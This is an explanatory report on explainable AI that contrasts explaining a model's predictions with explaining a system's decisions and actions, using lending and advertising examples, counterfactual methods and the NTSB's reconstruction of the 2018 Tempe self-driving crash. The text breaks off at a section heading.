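# Explaining What an AI System Does, as Distinct from Explaining What Its Models Predict

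## Predictions, decisions and actions: what is being explained

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what AI systems produce in terms people can understand. Most of its methods apply to a *predictive model*, a function that maps an input to a score, a probability or a label. Outside the laboratory, though, people mostly encounter such models inside larger systems that act on their outputs, and they usually want an explanation of what the system did.

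Suppose a lender's model estimates a 22% chance that a loan applicant will default, and the lender's system refuses the loan. One can ask why the model estimated 22% rather than 8%, why the system refused a loan with an estimated 78% chance of repayment, and why the lender uses an automated system of this kind at all. The subject here is the refusal, and the 22% estimate matters as one of its causes. Whether lenders should use such systems is a question for law and politics, and is relevant here only where it bears on the system's purpose.

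### Model, rule, action, system

The literature uses its terms loosely, so this report defines three of them here. A *decision rule* is the part of a system that selects an action from predictions, costs, limits and policy. In the lending example, it turns the 22% into a refusal. The rule can be a simple cut-off; suppose this lender refuses anyone above 15%. A sensible cut-off depends on what the lender earns from good loans and loses on bad ones. An *action* is what the system does or recommends, such as refusing a loan, braking or calling a software tool. An *embedded AI system* is one or more models together with the rules, memory, tools and people that turn their outputs into actions.

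A *prediction explanation* is an account of why a model gave a certain output for a given input. An *action explanation* is an account of why a system took or recommended one action rather than another in its situation.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, insist on distinguishing decisions from classifications, which are easy to confuse when the decision is yes-or-no. A classifier predicts whether an applicant will default, while the lender chooses whether to lend. The applicant above has a 22% risk of default, so a classifier that picks the likelier outcome would predict repayment. The system still refuses the loan, and neither output is a mistake. Conversely, Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that a lender may accept a fairly risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough.

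The lending model learned from records of whether past borrowers repaid or defaulted, but the system outputs "lend" or "refuse", which may not match any label in those records. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also describe a firm deciding which customers should get a promotion. One model estimates the chance that a customer buys, another estimates how much the customer would spend, and the firm multiplies the two estimates to rank customers. In a made-up example, a customer with a 40% chance of spending $10 has an expected value of $4, while one with a 10% chance of spending $100 has an expected value of $10, so the second gets the offer despite being less likely to buy. Explaining why that customer's purchase probability is 10% would not explain why they got the offer.

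What there is to explain depends on whether a system acts or only recommends. If the lender's software sends the refusal letter itself, its decision rule determines the outcome. If it shows "refuse" to a loan officer who can overrule it, the software's action is the recommendation, and the refusal is the action of the larger system that includes the officer. Fernández-Loría and colleagues cite a field study in a radiology department where AI recommendations slowed the doctors down. The recommendations often conflicted with the doctors' own judgement, and the doctors, who couldn't see how the systems worked, often kept their own diagnoses. Even a complete explanation of the recommendations would therefore not have explained what happened to the patients.

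### How researchers explain a prediction

The most common prediction explanations are *importance weights*, numbers that represent how much each input feature contributed to the output. The two dominant methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). A model-agnostic method works by feeding the model inputs and collecting its outputs, and doesn't require access to its internals.

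LIME approximates a model near a single case with a simple weighted sum. For the loan applicant, it would generate many variants of the application, such as one with a slightly higher income and another with a slightly smaller loan, and run each through the model. It would then fit the sum to the results, giving the most influence to the variants most similar to the real application. The coefficients of that sum are the importance weights. The sum only has to match the model closely for applications similar to this one, and may match it poorly for applicants in general.

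SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a jointly earned payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are features. Suppose the model uses only income and loan amount, and this applicant has a low income and wants a large loan. The model estimates a 10% risk with both features at their average values, 14% with only the low income filled in, 12% with only the large loan filled in, and 22% with both. Income accounts for 4 points of the 12-point rise if it is filled in first and 10 if it is filled in second, because the two features together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order, which gives income 7 points.

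| Order of adding features | Income adds | Loan amount adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then loan amount | 4 points | 8 points |
| Loan amount, then income | 10 points | 2 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 points | 5 points |

The two averages sum to the full 12 points, which is part of the method's appeal. But the number of possible orders grows quickly, from six for three features to more than 3.6 million for ten, so SHAP samples them and approximates the averages. In a credit example built on real data, Fernández-Loría and colleagues used SHAP to attribute about 2.5 percentage points of one person's estimated default risk to the size of the loan.

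For images, the usual counterpart is a *saliency map*. Suppose the lender also has a neural network that estimates the probability that a scanned payslip is forged. A common method computes how much a tiny change in each pixel would change that probability, then colours the pixels accordingly. If the bright patch falls on the salary figure, the network was sensitive to something there, but the viewer has to guess whether it was the font, the amount or something else.

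A *counterfactual explanation* is a smallest set of inputs whose change would have changed the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define this formally. Let C be the decision-making system, I the application and c the decision the system made. For a set of features E, let I′(E) be the application with those features reset to some reference value, such as the average. Then E explains the decision if C(I′(E)) ≠ c, so that resetting the set changes the decision, and if C(I′(E′)) = c for every smaller set E′ inside E, so that nothing can be removed from the set. E is "smallest" only in this sense, and another explanation may have fewer features.

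In the toy case, resetting income to the average lowers the estimate to 12%, and resetting the loan amount lowers it to 14%. Both are below the 15% cut-off, so the system lends in either case. This gives two counterfactual explanations, each with one feature. Resetting both features is not a third explanation, because resetting either one is enough. The importance weights don't show this. Subtracting the loan amount's 5 points from 22% gives 17%, which would wrongly suggest another refusal.

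The causes that a counterfactual identifies are causes inside the system. A higher income would have changed the lender's answer, but that doesn't show it would have made this person more likely to repay. A counterfactual explains an action only if the researcher runs the whole system, including the cut-off. Researchers can also run the model alone and ask what would have changed its label. According to Fernández-Loría and colleagues, researchers have proposed dozens of counterfactual methods, and most of them explain the model's label in this way.

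The importance weights in the table do not depend on the decision rule. If the lender raised its cut-off from 15% to 25% and approved the loan, income would still get 7 points and loan amount 5.

### Two strands of explainable AI

Researchers largely started by explaining actions and turned to predictions later.

Expert systems, which reasoned with rules that programmers wrote down from specialists' knowledge, already explained their advice in the 1970s. The standard example is MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how its explanations worked. During a consultation, the doctor could respond to any of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. In one sample session, the doctor does this when asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN then displays the goal behind the question, which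 is to determine the organism's category, along with the facts already established and the rule being tested: given those facts, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displays the next goal up, which is to determine the organism's identity. Typing HOW displays the grounds for a fact, which in one case are that the doctor had supplied it at question 11.

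The program could do this because it kept a tree of its goals that recorded which rules it had tried under each, which had succeeded, and why the others had failed. When MYCIN asked a question, WHY explained that action by giving its purpose.

A generation later, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) used the phrase "explainable AI" in the same spirit. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* describes Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army officers. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers, and the software breaks each order to a platoon into tasks for smaller and smaller units. The player may not see how one soldier's movements follow from the original order and blame the software for a bad plan. So the game logs what its AI does, and in the review after the mission the player can click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions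 about the platoon.

The menu's five questions cover the platoon's mission, the status of that mission, how the platoon has divided itself up, how many soldiers it has, and how much ammunition is left. Van Lent and colleagues say that none is a "why" question because the software stored the instruction to secure a building's perimeter before assaulting it but not the purpose of that instruction, and so could not have explained it to a player. Early versions also explained the behaviour of squads and smaller teams. The developers removed those explanations, partly because they exposed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine, although explanations are arguably most useful in such cases.

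Debrief, an older system from 1994 that van Lent and colleagues discuss, went further in one respect, giving what is recognisably a counterfactual explanation of an action. It recalled a simulated pilot's state at the moment of a decision, altered that state in various ways, and found which parts had been critical to what the pilot did next.

Machine learning then replaced hand-written rules, and the readable trace was lost. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, responded with a large programme. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set out two strands. In the data analysis strand, a system would pick out events of interest in video and other data, and an intelligence analyst would need to know why it had recommended them. In the autonomy strand, a simulated vehicle or robot would learn how to behave by reinforcement learning (trial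 and reward), and an operator would need to know why it had acted as it did. For autonomy, DARPA expected that explanations might have to cover planning, decision and control modules as well as the learned part. But it focused the programme as a whole on explainable machine learning, because it considered the learned components the most critical and the most opaque.

Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that, of the 11 teams that built systems, five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both. The diagram of the programme's central idea lists questions a user might ask, beginning with "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" These are questions about conduct, but the example next to them is a network that labels a photograph as a cat, and the sample explanation is that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws.

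Outside the programme, most attention went to single predictions. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, complained that even work on explaining decisions had dealt mainly with isolated ones, and hardly at all with agents that pursue a task over time. They wanted agents that could report which alternatives they had considered and why they had chosen as they did, and knew of no system that met all their requirements. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, distinguished *data-driven* from *goal-driven* explainable AI. Data-driven explainable AI tries to make sense of a black-box model's output given the input data. Goal-driven explainable AI, or explainable agency, tries to build agents and robots that can explain their behaviour to a lay user. They found that most existing reviews covered the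 data-driven kind. Their own search for goal-driven work found 62 papers from the decade to 2018, nearly half of them from its last two years. Many of these papers were conceptual, tested nothing or used fairly simple scenarios.

A later count supports the same conclusion, though only weakly. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, tabulated the open problems raised in 58 papers, nearly all of them surveys. The need for more formal rigour appeared in 23 papers, reinforcement learning in four, planning in two and explainable agency in one. The evidence is weak because the count measures what survey writers thought worth mentioning, which is not quite the same as what researchers were doing. The emphasis on prediction extends even to definitions. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as reasoning applied to transparent insights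 into "predictive systems", interpreted against background knowledge and in a context. Their careful definition gives considerable attention to the person who receives the explanation, but it does not separately cover what a system does with its predictions.

The labels "data-driven" and "goal-driven" are useful, but they don't correspond to the difference between predictions and actions. The lender's system is data-driven, with no planner and nothing resembling a robot's intentions, yet it takes an action when it refuses someone a loan. A delivery robot is goal-driven, but it may swerve because a vision model misclassified a shadow as a child. Language-model agents, in which a trained network works through a task by calling tools, are both data-driven and goal-driven.

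## How a score becomes a decision

In the toy lending case, raising the cut-off from 15% to 25% changed the decision from refusal to approval without changing any importance weight. This example illustrates a general argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. An action depends on a prediction and on other things, such as costs, limits and policy.
2. Those other things can change, and change the action, while the prediction stays fixed.
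3. An explanation of the prediction contains nothing about them.
4. So an explanation of the prediction does not by itself explain the action.

The third premise is close to true by definition, because a researcher computes importance weights for a default estimate by running the default model, and the lender's profit margin isn't one of that model's inputs. The first premise has minor exceptions, such as a weather app that only displays its prediction of a "70% chance of rain". The words "by itself" matter too. If an examiner publishes a pass mark of 50, a candidate who learns why she got 46 needs no further explanation of why she failed. A little arithmetic is enough to establish the second premise.

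### Where a cut-off comes from

Let p be the estimated probability that an applicant defaults, r the amount the lender earns if the applicant repays, and L the amount it loses on a default. Refusing earns nothing. The expected profit from lending is (1 − p)r − pL, which is positive when

p < r / (r + L).

Take a $100 loan that the lender loses entirely on default, so that L = 100. If the lender earns $30 on a repaid loan, the cut-off is 30/130, or 23.1%. If it earns $25, the cut-off is 25/125, or 20%. The applicant with an estimated risk of 22% falls between the two. At the higher margin the lender expects to make $1.40 on this loan and grants it. At the lower one it expects to lose $2.50 and refuses. (The 15% cut-off in the earlier example corresponds to earning about $17.65.)

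If the lender's borrowing costs rise at the end of February and its margin falls from $30 to $25, it might refuse an application in March that it would have accepted in February. The application, the model and the importance weights would all be the same.

The rule matters less for applicants whose estimated risk is far from the cut-off. At an estimated risk of 80%, the lender would have to earn more than $400 on a repaid $100 loan to expect a profit. Almost any lender would refuse, so the estimate explains nearly all of the refusal. An explanation of the prediction leaves out the most when the applicant is near the cut-off.

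*Utility* is the general name for what r and L measure. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) defines it as a function u(a, y), the value of taking action a and then seeing outcome y. In the lending case, u(lend, repay) is r, u(lend, default) is −L, and refusing is worth zero under either outcome. The function does not depend on the applicant's features or the outcome probabilities, so two lenders who agree on every probability can still act differently if their utilities differ.

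### Weights for the score and weights for the decision

The margin example changes the rule for a fixed score, whereas Fernández-Loría and colleagues keep the rule fixed and look for features that change the score but not the decision. They use three small artificial systems, each of which acts if its score is at least 1. Each system has three yes-or-no features, A1, A2 and A3, all present in the case they consider.

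One system computes its score as A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3, which comes to 22 when all three features are present. A3 has the largest Shapley value, 10 compared with 6 each for A1 and A2, but it can never affect what the system does. It adds to the score only when A1 or A2 is present, and either of those alone brings the score to 1, which is enough for the system to act. Removing A3 lowers the score from 22 to 2, and the system still acts.

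One partial fix is to compute Shapley values for the decision, counting "act" as 1 and "don't act" as 0. The values become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so A3 correctly gets no weight. The fix is only partial because the other two systems have exactly the same weights for the decision, even though their scores are quite different.

| Score | What the rule amounts to | Weights for the decision | Counterfactual explanations |
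|---|---|---|---|
| A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3 | Act if A1 or A2 is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A1, A2} |
| A1·A2 | Act if A1 and A2 are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A1}; {A2} |
| A1 + A2 − 2·A1·A2 − A1·A3 − A2·A3 + 3·A1·A2·A3 | With A3, act if A1 and A2 are both present; without A3, act if exactly one is | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A1}; {A2}; {A3} |

Suppose A1 is a low income, A2 is a large loan, and the action is a refusal. If either problem is enough for a refusal, the applicant has to fix both. If the lender refuses only when it finds both, she has to fix only one. The weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so she cannot tell from them which case she is in.

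In the last row, removing A3 reverses the system's decision, even though A3 has a weight of zero. Depending on the order in which the features are added, A3 contributes +1 twice, −1 twice and 0 twice, which averages to zero. Nobody would design a lending rule like this, but neural networks and similar models do learn interactions between features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the averaging, and they seem right. A researcher could publish the contributions for every order instead of the average, but readers would then have to sort through what amounts to a large set of counterfactuals.

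### Searching for the inputs that decided the case

The set of features in a counterfactual explanation must be *causal* (resetting it changes the decision) and *irreducible* (no feature can be left out). Checking every possible set is feasible for 12 features, which have 4,096 subsets, but not for 64, which have about 18 quintillion.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore use the score to guide the search. The search keeps a list of candidate feature sets and at each step tries the one that lowers the score most. If the decision stays the same, the search forms larger sets by adding one feature to that set, and lists those that don't contain an explanation already found. If the decision changes, it looks within the set for a smaller one that also changes the decision, and records the smaller set. It stops after 30 steps unless the user asks for more.

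For the system with a score of 22, the search first removes A3, the irrelevant feature, because that lowers the score most, to 2. The system still acts. Removing A1 as well lowers the score to 1, and the system still acts. The decision changes only when the search also removes A2 and the score falls to 0. The search then checks the subsets of {A1, A2, A3} for irreducibility, finds that A3 was not needed, and records {A1, A2}.

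Users can also assign a penalty to changing each feature, and the search will then favour sets that move the score most per unit of penalty. For example, a system might warn a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack. The explanation "You would not have received this warning if you were a woman" may be correct, but he can't act on it. Giving sex an infinite penalty steers the search towards his daily habits.

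The procedure is a heuristic and may miss the explanation that requires the smallest change. Later methods give stronger guarantees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys several that compute the nearest counterfactual using integer programming, a standard technique for finding the best of a large number of discrete options. One does most of its computation in advance and then answers each query within milliseconds. Others look for a few explanations that together cover a whole group of people. But the survey's formulation of the optimal counterfactual requires the desired class to score higher than every other class, which is how a classifier picks a label. A lender with a 20% cut-off would have to write its own rule into that constraint. Otherwise, the method would find an optimal explanation for a decision the lender didn't make.

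### Loans, adverts and donation requests

Fernández-Loría and colleagues looked for the same effects in real data, beginning with loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They kept the 71,938 loans that ran for three years at 13% interest and trained a model on 70% of them, using 12 features such as income, loan amount and length of credit history. They then simulated a lender that refuses anyone with an estimated default risk above 23%. The refusals are hypothetical, because everyone in the data had received a loan.

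SHAP weights were computed for the decision itself on four of the refused loans, and loan amount had the largest weight in all four. The applicant for Loan 1 wanted $28,000, and she couldn't tell from the weights alone whether asking for less would have been enough to get the loan approved. The counterfactual search found six explanations for the refusal. One was the loan amount by itself, which was $16,122 above average. Another combined her below-average income with her short credit history. Loan 4 had the same top features by weight but 15 counterfactual explanations, only one of which also applied to Loan 1.

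The researchers then changed the cut-off for Loan 4, assuming the applicant could change only the loan amount and income. At a cut-off of 23%, changing either one reverses the refusal, but at 20.5% the applicant has to change both. Each has a weight of 0.5 at both cut-offs. By the formula above, a lender that loses $100 on a default would lower its cut-off this much if its earnings on a repaid loan fell from about $30 to about $26.

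The advertising study used data on 587,745 American Facebook users and the 10,822 pages they could have Liked. An imaginary firm wants to reach people over 50, so it targets the 1% of users with the highest estimated probability of being that old, which in this data means anyone above 41.1%. One of those users is 34 years old, with an estimate of 42%. Based on that estimate, this user is probably not over 50, but the firm sends the advert anyway because 42% is high compared with everyone else.

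This user had Liked 64 pages. The researchers ran SHAP five times to find the three most important ones, and only Paul McCartney's page made all five lists. The inconsistency came from sampling and went away when the researchers drew eight times as many samples, so it is a practical problem with SHAP rather than one of principle. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second, and the researchers show five of its explanations, each consisting of a single page. The firm would have left the user alone without the Like for any one of Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen or the website Brain Pickings. For some users, though, the short explanations relied on pages that few people know. When the researchers penalized obscure pages, the search tended to return somewhat longer lists of familiar ones, such as Pink Floyd and *American Idol*.

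In the donation study, a system combines two predictions to decide which households should get a letter asking for money for a national veterans' organisation. One model estimates the chance that a household gives, another estimates how much it would give, and the system multiplies the two estimates and writes to the top 5% of households. For one household that got a letter, the two models' lists of the five most important features had only one feature in common. Neither list shows whether the household was selected for its likelihood of giving or for the likely size of its donation.

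The average size of the household's past gifts had a negative weight in the model that estimates the gift amount, so it might seem to count against sending a letter. But it appears in all six counterfactual explanations for the decision, always with the size of the latest gift and at least one other feature. Whether the household included a male veteran had one of the larger weights but appears in none of the explanations.

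All three studies are demonstrations on simulated systems by researchers who were proposing the alternative. They show that these mismatches occur with real data and ordinary models, but not how often.

### When one case depends on the others

The 41.1% cut-off in the advertising study is the score that 1% of users exceed, and the donation system's cut-off is whatever score admits 5% of households. A household can therefore lose its letter because another household's score went up. The lending formula leaves out this possibility because it is applied to each loan separately, on the assumption that the lender has money for every profitable one.

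*ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of college admissions. Eight applicants have marks for school grades, a standardised test and an essay. The college gives grades and the test a weight of 0.4 each and the essay 0.2, and interviews the top four. Ranking the applicants on the essay alone puts the same four people at the top in the same order, apparently because the essay separates these applicants better than the other marks do. Fourth place, however, depends on how the college breaks a tie. If the third-placed applicant, Dia, raises her essay mark from 4 to 5, her total goes from 4.4 to 4.6 and she stays third.

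The same thing happens in a real ranking of computer science departments. For Texas A&M, interdisciplinary research contributes most to the score, but research on computer systems contributes most to the rank. Pliatsika and colleagues therefore compute Shapley values for the rank itself, or for a place in the top group. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) divides credit for the result among the numbers in the formula instead of the applicant's marks. The essay's weight of 0.2 can then receive a share, so the explanation includes part of the decision rule.

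A limit on places also undermines the advice people might draw from a counterfactual. Suppose 100 people apply for 40 places, and the lowest successful score is 70. The college tells 30 of the rejected applicants to reach 70 next time, and they all do. Now 70 people with a score of 70 or more are competing for the same 40 places, so 30 of them will be rejected.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies this situation with a fixed scoring model, so that only the cut-off can move. In experiments on four real datasets and two synthetic ones, every rejected applicant within reach of the old cut-off was told to aim for it. They spent effort doing so, but hardly more of them got in than with no advice. Aiming higher worked better but took more effort. In one test on Californian income data, with places for 40% of the population, the share of initially rejected people who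 succeeded rose from 9.6% to 51.4% when Jabbari let each person spend six times as much effort. With that many places, the share can't exceed two thirds, and reaching that limit would mean displacing everybody who had a place before. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) similarly reports that when people can choose among several providers, the best advice for each person considered alone may stop being valid once capacity is limited.

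"Your score was below 70" is thus a true but incomplete explanation of a rejection, which also depended on 40 other people scoring 70 or more.

This dependence is strongest with optimisers, which search for the best combination of choices within a set of constraints. For example, a hospital might use one to schedule all its operations together. The optimiser may give a patient a slot without scoring them individually.

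*Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2023) explains the decisions of systems that join a predictor to an optimiser. The predictor compares the present context, such as the time of day and the weather, with past observations and gives more weight to similar ones. The optimiser then picks the decision with the lowest weighted cost over those observations. The user names an alternative decision, and the method looks for the context closest to the present one that would have favoured it. In that context, a *relative explanation* requires the alternative to cost no more than the system's original decision, while an *absolute explanation* requires it to be the best decision available. The difference matters because, in the rain, a delivery company's old route might cost less than its new one but more than a third route.

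The main example is a drive across downtown Los Angeles, with travel times from Uber for 93 stretches of road. At midday the system recommended a northern route over a southern one. The method took about a minute to find that changing the time from midday to morning, while keeping the weather, day and month the same, would make the southern route optimal.

Some alternatives have no explanation of this kind. If the southern route had been slower in every past observation, no reweighting of those observations could have made it the better choice. The method also never varies the objective. In this example the system minimised the average travel time over the worst 30% of outcomes, as a cautious planner might. Minimising the ordinary average could have produced a different route in the same midday context, and a search through contexts would not reveal that.

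*Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) changes the optimisation problem itself, including its objective and constraints. It considers cases like a patient who can't get an earlier date for surgery, or a region that doesn't get a depot for disaster relief. Its toy example can be restated in terms of depots. Depots A, B and C cost $1 million, $2 million and $2 million, and can supply one, three and two towns. The planner has to supply at least three towns as cheaply as possible, so the optimiser opens only B, and officials near C want to know why it didn't open theirs.

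If C could supply three towns, opening C alone would be as good as opening B alone, and the optimiser might choose either. Engelhardt and colleagues call this a *weak* counterfactual explanation. A *strong* one guarantees the result. For example, if C could supply three towns and B only two, every best plan would include C. So C was not chosen partly because of how many towns B can supply.

Explanations like these take a lot of computation, because testing each proposed change means solving the planning problem again, and that problem is usually hard already. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that even deciding whether such an explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete, even if only one constraint can change. Their methods found the best explanation within a few hours when there were up to 40 items to choose among, but real schedules are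 often much larger.

### Is the system just a bigger model?

A sceptic could reply that cut-offs and optimisers are also functions, so joining them to the predictive model produces one larger function from inputs to actions, which researchers can explain with existing tools. On this view, their only mistake was to explain the model's prediction instead of the system's action.

Much of this is right. Running SHAP on the decision removed A3's misleading weight of 10, and the counterfactual search also treats the system as a box that takes in data and returns actions.

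The approach can work even when different companies own the parts. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) simulates a bank whose model uses a fraud score and a credit score from two other firms. Explaining the bank's model alone shows only that the two scores matter. So the bank calculates how much each score contributed and sends that figure to the firm that produced the score, which divides it among its own raw data. For example, if the credit score accounts for 6 points of someone's risk, and a missed payment accounts for two thirds of the difference between that credit score and the comparison case's, the missed payment gets 4 points. No firm has to reveal its model, but they all have to cooperate and use the same comparison cases.

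That last requirement can change the explanation. Chen and colleagues explained a model's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying, and found that his age and sex mattered most when they compared him with the general population. When they compared him with other older men instead, his sex no longer contributed and his physical activity mattered much more. They also caution that their method lacks some of the mathematical guarantees that make Shapley values attractive, and they suggest exact methods or simpler models when the stakes are high.

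End-to-end explanation works if someone can run the whole system or get its owners to cooperate, and if the action depends only on the data about the case. It has trouble with anything the system holds constant, such as the lender's margin, the number of places or the optimiser's objective. Attribution methods divide credit among inputs, so a constant gets none, however much it affected the result. If other applicants also affect the result, the input has to be the whole pool of applicants.

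The sceptic can answer by treating the constants as inputs. In this case, the applicant is at 22% and the lender's margin has fallen from $30 to $25. The baseline for comparison is an average applicant, at 10%, and the old margin. The average applicant would get the loan at either margin, and the actual applicant would have got it at the old one. The refusal therefore depends on both changes together, and the Shapley values attribute half of it to the applicant's data and half to the lender's margin. Changing the applicant's data to the average or restoring the lender's old margin would reverse the refusal, so each is a counterfactual explanation.

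This is a good explanation of the refusal, but it no longer supports the claim that explaining the prediction was enough. To produce it, the sceptic had to find the decision rule and add its contents to the explanation, and those contents are what was missing according to the original argument. The result can be called "a bigger model" or "a system", depending on taste.

Optimisers are hard to explain even on these terms. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) shows what can go wrong when someone treats an optimiser as a black box and, as LIME does, fits a separate simple formula to each of its choices. In its small example, the optimiser sets two quantities and may use at most 10 units of a resource, but the two fitted formulas together describe a plan that uses about 11.7. The optimiser could never have chosen that plan, so it's hard to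 see what the formulas explain. Otto and colleagues propose a method that penalises such violations during the fitting, so someone must first write out the objective and the constraints.

### Many explanations, chosen defaults and an unexplained rule

Counterfactual explanations also have weaknesses, and the most familiar is that one decision can have many of them. Loan 4 had 15. The number is limited because no explanation can contain another, but the limit is 924 for 12 features and roughly doubles with each additional feature. If a feature can take any value, rather than only a preset default, there can be infinitely many explanations. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes this point about predictive models and uses a cost function to pick the best alternative.

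Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that having several explanations is not a flaw, because several different changes would each have altered the decision, and that a cost function can rank the useful ones first. That seems fair, but whoever chooses the cost function influences which reasons people hear. Penalising obscure Facebook pages made the explanations easier to read, but the same method could keep an embarrassing reason permanently at the bottom of the list.

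The choice of default values can matter even more. For Loan 1, the researchers first reset each feature to its average and found six explanations, with the loan amount $16,122 too high and the income $9,065 too low. They then reset each feature to the value they would expect for an otherwise similar applicant whom the system would approve. By that standard, the loan amount was only $123 too high, the income was $32,568 too low, and income was the only explanation. The applicant, model and cut-off were the same both times. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that averages may suit an investor deciding whether to fund the loan, and that similar applicants may be a better standard for the person who wants it. SHAP also needs default values, so switching back to importance weights doesn't avoid this choice.

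The definition also works best for actions that need evidence, such as flagging a card payment as suspicious. If someone asks why the bank did *not* flag a payment, the answer is usually that there wasn't enough evidence. That is true of nearly every payment, so it doesn't help much if this one turns out to be a fraud.

No change to the applicant's data explains why the cut-off is 20%. Including the lender's margin among the inputs explains more, but not why the margin fell or why the lender sets its cut-off by expected profit at all. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that to know why the rules are what they are, people need an explanation of the process behind a model's development as well as of the model. They were writing about machine learning, but the point applies at least as well to a cut-off. The lender might have chosen 20% because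 of its cost of funds or pressure from a regulator, or someone might have typed the number in years ago and nobody has looked at it since. The refusals and counterfactuals would be the same in each case, so running the system again with any inputs would not show which explanation is right. An investigator would have to read the lender's records or ask the people who set the number.

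## When several components produce one action: the Tempe crash

Outsiders rarely get to read such records, but a fatal crash in 2018 produced an unusually full set. On the evening of 18 March, a test car with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the system into a Volvo XC90 and paid an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. Uber gave the car's logs to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the logs to reconstruct what each part of the system did.

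The action to be explained is that the car did not brake for Herzberg. Its speed fell from almost 45 mph to 39 mph at impact, but the system was already slowing down for a right turn it had planned at the next junction rather than to avoid her.

### The last six seconds

When the car's sensors (radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses) detected an object, the software labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then assigned the object a *goal*, meaning where such an object would usually go. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along it. The software predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions (its *tracking history*). If that path crossed the car's own, the system adjusted its plan, and if a gentle adjustment wasn't enough, it treated the situation as an emergency.

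The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it assumed they would stay where they were. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could project a path from their observed speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
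|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
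| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The software classified Herzberg as a "bicycle" at both 2.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, and the car carried on. At 1.2 seconds, it placed her in the car's lane and treated the situation as an emergency. The same explanation of the classifier's output could apply at both moments, so it can't explain why the system responded differently.

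### What a saliency map would add

The NTSB did not publish a saliency map of the classifier, but suppose an engineer made one for the moment when the label first became "bicycle", and it highlighted the wheels and frame. (The labels came from lidar, so the map would colour laser returns instead of pixels.) The engineer might conclude that the classifier needed more training examples of people pushing bicycles. A series of maps might also show why the label kept changing.

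This would fill a gap, because the public record doesn't settle why the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. In one passage the NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk. In another it says the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, a press account from shortly before the final report, reports that the system couldn't label anyone a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. If that is correct, even the classifier's output depended partly on a rule. The map might show why the classifier chose "bicycle" over "vehicle", but the rule would have excluded "pedestrian" whatever the sensors picked up.

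The map would also omit everything after the labelling, including the discarded history, the assigned goals, the limits on braking and the operator's phone use.

The car would probably have braked if the software had labeled Herzberg a pedestrian and kept that label. A single correct label would have erased her tracking history, as any change of label did, and left her without a goal. Only a steady "pedestrian" label would have let the software project her path from her speed. A steady label did not help when it was wrong. Between 3.9 and 1.5 seconds before impact, whenever "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted for more than one reading, the software predicted a path along the next lane, where vehicles and bicycles normally go. Nobody has published a test that corrects the label and leaves the rest of the system unchanged, so this conclusion rests on the NTSB's description of the design.

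### Predicting her path

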